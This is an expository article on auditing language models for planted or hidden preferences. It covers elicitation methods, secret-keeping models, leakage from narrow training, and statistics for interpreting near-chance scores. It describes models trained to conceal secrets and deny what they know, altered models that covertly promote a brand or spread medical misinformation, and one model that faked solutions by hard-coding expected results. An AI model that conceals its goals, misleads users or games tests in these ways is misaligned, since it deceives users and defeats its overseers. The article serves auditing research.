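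Sometimes an agent has the right evidence but draws no conclusion from it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Anyone judging an elicitation method should therefore look at both the accuracy of its output and the success rate of an investigator who uses it. Shenoy and colleagues report both for their adapter. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but an agent using it succeeded in 59% of runs. The next-best tool in their comparison reached 53%, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for continuing varied texts, which leaves the adapter only about one point ahead.

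The adapter also makes false reports. When *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested it on seven planted behaviours, it missed some entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. The paper's own adapter detected all seven and made about half as many false reports, but it needs the dataset on which the model was trained, which an outside investigator may not have.

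### Recovering a secret word

A guess at a single word is either right or wrong, so no judge has to decide whether "sceptical of regulation" matches "opposes AI laws". In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The word is absent from the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. The method that the three successful teams used wouldn't work here, because there is no document to find.

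A secret word resembles a hidden preference in that it shapes what the model writes while the model refuses to state it. The May 2025 study compared several ways of questioning the model with two ways of reading its activations, a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens. The logit lens converts the activations from an intermediate layer into the words the model would be most likely to produce if processing stopped at that layer.

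| Method | Right in at least one of ten tries | Right per try |
|---|---|---|
| asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| trick questions | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| prefilling before the game | 15.0% | 2.0% |
| prefilling after three turns of the game | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| another model guesses from the hints | 95.0% | 54.5% |
| logit lens, best guess | 35.0% | 16.5% |
| sparse autoencoder, best guess | 35.0% | 12.0% |
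| logit lens, five guesses | 75.0% | 35.0% |
| sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The two columns answer different questions. The left one counts a model as solved if any of ten tries gave the word, and the right one counts every try. For a method that is right 2.4% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰ = 22%

So a method that is wrong about 98 times in 100 could still score 17.5% in the left column. Cywiński and colleagues treat the left column as their main measure because an investigator can often check a short list by hand. That is reasonable if there is a way to check, and an investigator can check a suspected preference by offering the model new choices. Without a check, the investigator has up to ten different words and no way to tell which is right.

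An investigator who can't check which guesses are right might choose the most frequent of the ten. When scored on that choice, trick questions fell to 0% and the logit lens to 25%, while prefilling after a few turns still reached 60%.

The gap between the columns also shows that the logit lens works repeatedly on some words and hardly ever on others. If it had the same 16.5% chance on every try with every word, it should have found 84% of the words within ten tries, but it found only 35%. More tries would therefore help less than the accuracy suggests.

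Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues added two other kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2025). One model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction says. Another gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender. A small language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

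When the auditor could question the model directly, prefilling and writing the user's part both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instruction and the gender. Reading the activations also helped with these two secrets, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no sign of it. None of the methods worked well on the secret word, because training had suppressed that English word so strongly. Asking for it in another language noticeably improved prefilling.

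The percentages are not comparable across the three secrets because the auditor had a 50% chance of guessing the gender correctly, five attempts at the instruction, and one at the word. It is more useful to compare each trained model with its original version. Activations from the original Gemma didn't help the auditor at all, so the useful signal likely came from the planted secret.

### Auditors who needed hints

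In both of these studies, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) shows how much harder the task is without that knowledge. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues had one team alter one of two similar models, and another team work out which one had been altered and what was wrong with it. The auditing team could compare the altered model with the unaltered one, which may not be possible in a real audit.

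Four rounds used language models. In one, the alteration was a system prompt containing invented private data about the user, and the auditors extracted all of it without a hint. In the other three, the alteration was in the weights, and the auditors made little progress until they had hints.

One of these models promoted the detergent brand Tide. Standard benchmarks suggested only that it was worse at geography. Given prompts based on a hint, it invented Tide-themed companies, and emoji in the prompt triggered promotions. Most attempts to read its internals found nothing useful. Another model spread medical misinformation. The hint was to ask for a story about someone with cancer, and the altered model was more likely to give it a happy ending, but the auditors still didn't identify the misinformation. For a model that had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter, they had a strong hint and found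 the gap by comparing how predictable various phrases were to each model.

This is weak evidence about any particular technique, because it comes from four rounds and models of at most 7 billion parameters. But it matches the experience of Team 4, which also ran out of ideas about what to ask. A preference for Tide shows up when the conversation is about laundry, so auditors who never mention laundry will miss it, whether or not the model would have denied it.

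### Does the training give the preference away?

The main criticism of all these tests is that short, narrow training leaves marks that a natural preference would not, so a method may succeed by detecting those marks. The best evidence for this comes from Minder and colleagues. They ran 33 models with narrow extra training on the beginnings of random web texts unrelated to that training. For each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and averaged the differences across all the texts.

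For a model trained on sequences of numbers to love cats, one of these averages translated into words such as "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", even though the averages should have been meaningless. Adding a scaled-up version of such an average to the model's activations made it work cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist. An agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

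Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example has something to do with cats, the model can lower its training error by leaning towards cats on every input. Ordinary training covers nearly every topic, so a preference formed there would be less likely to leave such a constant trace.

The secret-word studies demonstrate the problem directly. In an early draft of the October paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on material related to the secret. They later found that this made reading the activations unrealistically effective for the secret word, so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation for the final version. The May results for the logit lens and the autoencoder may be inflated for the same reason, since the training data described there consists only of rounds of the game.

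Document-trained models can leak material from their training even in plain text. Researchers ran the Qwen versions of AuditBench without the usual system prompt and reported in a forum post that 15.2% of 18,584 outputs mentioned the fictional model or company from the training documents. In a sample of 300 of those outputs, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of these also stated the hidden behaviour as a fact. By this estimate, around 3% of all outputs stated the hidden behaviour in response to unrelated prompts.

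In the comments, another team described a method that exploits this leakage. It has the altered model continue many openings, then ranks the results by how much more probable they are under the altered model than under a trusted reference model. Text from the secret training often ranks near the top, sometimes word for word. The team said that an auditor with this tool had an average detection rate of 0.73 on AuditBench, higher than with any other tool so far, and detected the behaviour in nearly all the document-trained models. The 0.73 is preliminary, because it comes from a revision the team was still finishing of a paper that originally covered other public models. The team read the result as a warning about the benchmark, because a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would not leak in this way.

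The forum post also argued that the extra training damages models more generally. Most of the altered models made less coherent choices and followed instructions less well, although many still did well on a standard knowledge test. A utility model fitted to a damaged model may therefore show unclear preferences unrelated to the planted one.

A member of the AuditBench team replied that one symptom, broken reasoning, came from the format they had used to train the Qwen models, and that the main results came from Llama. Another commenter found most of the evidence of general damage weak and thought the models were about as good at being assistants as before. But this commenter accepted much of the leakage criticism, saying the models' quirks are more prominent than they should be for a test of auditing methods.

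Concealment training creates a bias in the other direction, because nobody trains a model to hide its natural preferences under questioning. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their concealment training may be unrealistic. Leakage mostly inflates the performance of methods that read activations or compare the model with its original version, while concealment training mostly lowers the performance of methods that question the model. A ranking of the two kinds of method on these models may therefore not hold for natural preferences.

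### Making the test fairer

The simplest fix is to mix unrelated data into the training set. Minder and colleagues found that this removes most of the trace, but in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well, so the experimenter has to measure the behaviour again after changing the mixture. Using training examples that don't all share a theme also helps. For a gouda preference, that would mean spreading the cheese choices among thousands of unrelated conversations. The forum post proposed making the training resemble what laboratories do, and shaping the model's motives so that the behaviour follows from them.

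Another approach is to test methods on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues train a small, randomly chosen part of the weights on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, then compare the model's progress with that of a control. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour needs less training to show it openly. This training teaches the behaviour rather than eliciting it, but how readily the model learns is evidence of whether it already had the behaviour.

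One experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier search had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the add-on's weights brought the false claims to 64% of the level reached by training all of them, and the other two behaviours to 0%.

Leakage from a planted behaviour can't explain this result, because no behaviour was planted. But false claims about running code may be easier to teach than rage. A comparison between models addresses that objection better. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, needed only 15–25% of the weights to reach its full level of distress, while two models without that tendency did not reach their full levels.

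The percentage of weights trained matters, since training too few teaches the model nothing and training all of them removes the difference. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The method can only confirm a suspicion, so someone would have to think of gouda before training on examples of it.

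## Reading a score near chance

ICM scored at chance on the sun poems because the model had no preference for it to find. But a method can also score at chance on a model that does have the preference, and the experimenter can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. Before looking for a cause, the experimenter should work out how close to chance the result really is.

### What 200 pairs can detect

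Suppose a method picks the right poem in 104 of 200 pairs, a score of 52%. The standard error, which measures how far such a score typically falls from the method's true accuracy, is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from about 45% to 59%. Guessing could easily produce this result, but so could a method with a true accuracy of 58%.

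The number of pairs to collect depends on the smallest effect the experimenter wants to detect. Power is the probability that a test finds a difference from chance when there is one, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a true accuracy p and the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True accuracy | Pairs needed for 80% power |
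|---|---|
| 70% | about 47 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Detecting an accuracy half as far from chance takes roughly four times as many pairs. With 200 pairs, the experimenter would detect a true accuracy of 55% only a little more than a quarter of the time. That accuracy may still be worth detecting, because it is what a method would score if it followed the sun rule in one pair out of ten and guessed in the rest.

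These figures assume independent pairs. Showing 200 pairs in both orders produces 400 answers, but the sample size is still 200 pairs, and running a method ten times on the same pairs doesn't increase it.

### Showing that a score is close to chance

"Not significantly different from chance" means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and a small test rarely detects one. With 20 pairs, any score from 30% to 70% fits this description.

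To show that a method's accuracy is close to chance, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, which is the smallest departure from chance that would matter. If chance is 50% and the margin is 5 points, they have to reject both the hypothesis that the true accuracy is 45% or lower and the hypothesis that it is 55% or higher. Testing each at the 5% level amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

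The score of 52% on 200 pairs has a 90% interval from 46% to 58%, so the experimenter can claim that the accuracy is within 10 points of chance, but not within 5. Even a score of exactly 50% would not support the narrower claim, because the interval would still extend 5.8 points each way. A method that guesses at random needs about 860 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that its accuracy is within 5 points of chance. Negative controls need a test like this because the experimenter wants to claim that the method found nothing.

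*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used a similar rule to compare two small neural networks. Both took as input the activations of Ouro, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token, and predicted which of two replies a person had preferred. One network scored each reply separately, while the other processed both together. Before fitting them, Kirin decided to conclude that the second network had an advantage if the 95% interval for its lead lay above zero, and that it had no advantage of more than one point if the interval lay below one point. Any other result would leave the question unresolved.

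In the main comparison, the lead was 0.7 points with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which left it unresolved whether there was a real advantage. In two further comparisons, the intervals ran from −1.0 to 0.4 and from −0.7 to 0.7, which ruled out an advantage of more than one point. The result of a conventional significance test would have been "no significant difference" in all three cases.

### When chance is not 50%

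If researchers score both directions and keep the better one, as they often do with probes trained without labels, a method that guesses can never score below 50%. With 200 pairs, its expected score is

50% + 0.80 × 3.5% = 52.8%

Here 3.5% is the standard error and 0.80 is the average distance from zero of a standard normal variable. A guessing method will also exceed 55.8% in one test in ten instead of one in twenty.

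Choosing the best layer of the network raises the chance level further. When Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS, they reported the best CCS score across both directions and all layers, which was 53.0% on Alpaca. If they used the full test set of 933 items, choosing the better direction would raise the expected score of a guessing method to 51.3%, and also choosing the best of ten unrelated layers would raise it to 53.1%. The layers of a real network are related, so the exact chance level is hard to calculate, but CCS may have found nothing on Alpaca. Reporting the best score favoured CCS over their own method, ICM, which scored 68.0%, so it doesn't weaken their comparison.

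The experimenter can set the direction on separate pairs, as Farquhar and colleagues did. Otherwise, they can measure the chance level by flipping a coin for each pair to decide whether to reverse its golden label, then rerunning the whole scoring procedure, including the choice of direction and layer. Repeating this a thousand times shows what scores those choices produce when the labels are random. Canavan and colleagues used a probe with random weights as their baseline and chose its direction in the same favourable way as for the trained probes. This baseline can score higher than the randomly reversed labels if the feature is so prominent that almost any direction in the activations picks it up.

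Averaging can also hide runs that recover the sun rule in opposite directions. If five of ten runs score 96% and the other five score 4%, the average is 50%, but every run is 46 points from chance. Guessing on 200 pairs would put a run only 2.8 points from chance on average. If seven runs scored 96% and three scored 4%, the average would be 68%, which looks like a weak preference even though every run showed a strong one.

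Comparing the runs with one another can detect this cancellation even without golden labels. If their errors are independent, two of these runs will agree on about 92% of pairs when they have the same direction and about 8% when they have opposite directions, while two runs that are guessing will agree on about half. Agreement doesn't show which rule the runs found, since runs that all judged quality would agree too. The same cancellation can happen inside a single method that combines many probes. Canavan and colleagues prevented it in one of their methods by reversing any probe that disagreed with the current combination on at least half of the examples.

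If a method has to describe the preference in words, the chance level depends on how often the judge accepts a wrong guess, so 50% is the wrong baseline. Suppose an investigator questions 20 models, each with a different planted preference, and makes one guess about each. A judge accepts five of the guesses, or 25%. To estimate the chance level, the experimenter can have the judge compare each guess with the preferences of the other 19 models, which gives 380 mismatched pairs. If the judge accepts 30 of these, the chance level is about 8%, and five or more successes out of 20 would occur by luck only about 2% of the time. With ten independent guesses per model, the chance level would be about 57%, so a score of 25% would be below chance.

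### The noise ceiling

Golden labels for a native preference come from the model's own choices, which don't always follow its preference. Suppose a model picks the cheese it prefers 70% of the time, and a method correctly identifies the preferred cheese in 60% of pairs. The method's answer matches the model's recorded choice when both follow the preference or both go against it:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

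The score is therefore 54%, although the method is right about the preference 60% of the time. A perfect method would score only 70%, which is the noise ceiling. To recover the method's accuracy on the preference itself, rescale the distance from chance:

50% + (54% − 50%) / (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 60%

Rescaling corrects the estimate but adds no information. With 200 pairs, it widens the 95% interval from about 7 points each way to about 17. Detecting the preference takes about 1,220 pairs instead of 195, because the experimenter has to distinguish a score of 54%, rather than 60%, from chance.

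The 70% has to come from repeated questions. If a model follows its preference 70% of the time, two independent answers to the same question agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. So if A is the rate of agreement, the noise ceiling is

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is higher than the 58% itself. Asking each question five times and using the majority answer raises the ceiling to 84% and the method's score to 57%. The experimenter then needs only about 430 pairs but has to collect 2,150 answers instead of 1,220, so repeating questions makes sense only if good pairs are harder to obtain than answers.

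In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models choose between films from a list of 200. They collected 20,000 choices from each model and fitted a Bradley-Terry score to every film. The scores predicted between 68.9% and 83.0% of the choices on held-out pairs, depending on the model. Jee and Shaw report that this was 82–90% of the maximum that each model's consistency allowed.

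Those percentages are shares of raw accuracy, which makes weak results look better than they are. If the lowest accuracy, 68.9%, belongs to the model with the lowest share, 82%, that model's ceiling was 68.9/0.82, or 84%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, which is already 60% of that ceiling. Measured from chance, the fitted scores gained only 19 of the 34 available points, or 56%. For the best model, with 83.0% accuracy and a 90% share, the same calculation gives 78%.

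The ceiling also depends on which kinds of inconsistency count. When Jee and Shaw repeated identical questions with sampling randomness turned off, the models gave their usual answer at least 95.9% of the time. A ceiling of 84% must therefore allow for another source of inconsistency, perhaps the order of the films, which was randomised for every question. Jee and Shaw also paired many films with similar scores, because such pairs are the most informative for ranking. Choices between nearly tied films are harder to predict, so random pairs would probably have produced higher accuracy.

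Changing the question can have a larger effect than noise. In the four models tested, rankings from questions worded with "prefers", "likes more" or "closer to your taste" correlated with each other at 0.84 or more on average. They correlated at only about 0.3 on average with rankings from a question about what to recommend to a general audience. Two rankings with that correlation put two random films in the same order about 60% of the time. If the golden labels came from one kind of question and the method used the other, even a perfect method would score not far above chance.

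### Seven explanations for a null result

Once the experimenter has the right chance level and ceiling, a result near chance still has several possible causes.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| the preference is absent | about 50% in every run and subset, and the model's own choices ignore the rule too | have the model choose between new options, and try the method on a model with the preference planted |
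| the preference is present, but another feature wins | runs agree with one another, and their labels follow the other feature | score the labels against that feature, and score the pairs separately by which option has it |
| the items are faulty | a low score even with golden labels in the prompt | have two people label a sample, and look for identical or mislabelled options |
| the target is noisy | the model changes its answers on repeats, and the method does better on pairs with stable answers | repeat each question, estimate the ceiling and rescale |
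| refusals or order bias obscure it | many missing answers, or the same position chosen after a swap | count refusals, and average over both orders |
| the sign is wrong | a score far below 50%, or runs split between high and low | set the direction on separate pairs, and report each run |
| there are too few items | an interval that includes both chance and a useful accuracy | calculate the power, and collect more pairs |

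Several of these explanations can apply at once. A model may have a weak preference for gouda, choose inconsistently, and favour whichever cheese comes first. The first explanation is the hardest to establish from the method's score, because a method that is too weak also scores 50% everywhere. The model's choices are better evidence. If it picks the gouda menu in half of a large set of well-balanced pairs, under several wordings, there is probably no preference for any method to recover.

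The first row applies to the sun poems, since the preference belonged to the experimenter. The second row may apply too, because ICM probably labelled the poems by quality. Scoring its labels against quality ratings would show whether it did. The target isn't noisy, since a text search reproduces the golden labels exactly. Order bias should matter little if ICM applied its usual consistency rule for comparisons. The wrong sign is harder to rule out without each run's score.

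The number of pairs is unreported, but this matters less than usual for ruling out a complete leak of the golden labels. A chance score on even 50 pairs would be enough, since the interval would run from 36% to 64%. Ruling out a leak in one pair out of ten is much harder, because such a leak would raise the score only to 55%.

### Nineteen models and 92 research proposals

Experts' opinions about research are a more realistic target than a fondness for the sun. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each golden label comes from one researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion and whose scores for the two proposals differed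 by at least 2 points.

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. With 92 pairs, two standard deviations is about 10 points, and Baig and colleagues found that only Claude Fable 5, at 60%, was narrowly above that threshold. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 did better than chance, because if all 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would still be about 60% on average. The spread of the scores is also consistent with guessing. Their standard deviation was 5.1 points, and the value expected by chance is 5.2.

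The other 18 results are equally weak evidence that those models can't do the task. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would pass the threshold only about half the time. The 92 pairs also contain only 50 different proposals, four of which appear ten times each, so the dataset holds less information than 92 pairs with no proposals in common would.

A low score could also mean that the experts had no shared standard to predict. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other discussion pair only 53% of the time, counting judgments at every confidence level. Among strongly confident judgments after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. For the final benchmark it was 77%, with an interval of about 68% to 86%, measured on the 85 pairs where the other researchers' scores were not tied.

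The 77% agreement estimates human performance, not the noise ceiling. If both sides depart from a shared standard equally often and independently, 77% agreement implies that each follows it about 87% of the time, so a model that always followed the standard would score about 87%. The filtering was necessary because, by the same calculation, such a model would score only 62% if agreement were 53%. A model that followed the standard 60% of the time would then score about 52%.

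Some of the other explanations in the table also apply to TASTE. In 18 of its pairs, both proposals answer the same research question. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answers the question, but many did anyway. Fable 5 scored 31% on these pairs with the question shown and 47% without it. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answer different questions, it scored 69% with the questions shown. That 69% is better evidence of ability than the overall 60%, though it comes from splitting the data after the fact.

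Baig and colleagues reduced order bias by averaging over both orders, but the models most affected by order still tended to score lower. Fable 5 also refused some questions. The researchers filled these gaps with its answer for the reversed order, its answer at a lower reasoning effort or, as a last resort, Claude Opus 4.8's answer. This affected only 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt, but if refusals were common, using another model's answers could make the score partly a measure of that model.

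### A score too far below chance

A score far below chance also needs an explanation. In the first version of the Ouro study, from April 2026, Kirin reported that a linear probe correctly labeled a reply as preferred or rejected only 21.75% of the time. A probe that compared the two replies scored 84.5%. Kirin concluded that the model represents human preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each one.

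The score of 21.75% came from the way Kirin divided the data. Each pair produced two rows, one for the preferred reply and one for the rejected, and Kirin assigned the rows to training and test sets separately, so 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. The two replies share the whole preceding conversation but have opposite labels, so the probe learned to recognise the conversation and gave the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. If the probe was right on half of the test replies whose partner was not in the training set, it must have been right on only about 12% of the others to score 21.75% overall.

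When Kirin kept both replies of each pair on the same side of the split, the probe scored 54.9%. The comparing probe's score fell to 61.5%, because it had benefited from the same mistake: its test set contained mirror images of its training examples. When Kirin used both probes to rank the same pairs, their scores differed by only 0.7 points, which removed the main evidence for the original conclusion. Reversing the sign of the 21.75% would have turned it into 78.25%, but that score would also have been false.

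A third result in the first version was too high because of order bias. Kirin had tested a larger evaluator with the preferred reply always first, and it scored 95.2%. In the re-measurement, it scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first but only 19.2% with it second. Averaged over both orders, it scored 64.7%.

Kirin's second version corrected the split but introduced an error that lowered the score. It cut off the end of long conversations, the only place where the two replies differ. In 649 of 8,000 test pairs, the comparing probe therefore received two identical texts and gave them equal scores. Kirin counted each tie as a mistake, which put the probe's accuracy at 56.5%. Counting each tie as half right, as one would for a guess, raises it to 60.6%.
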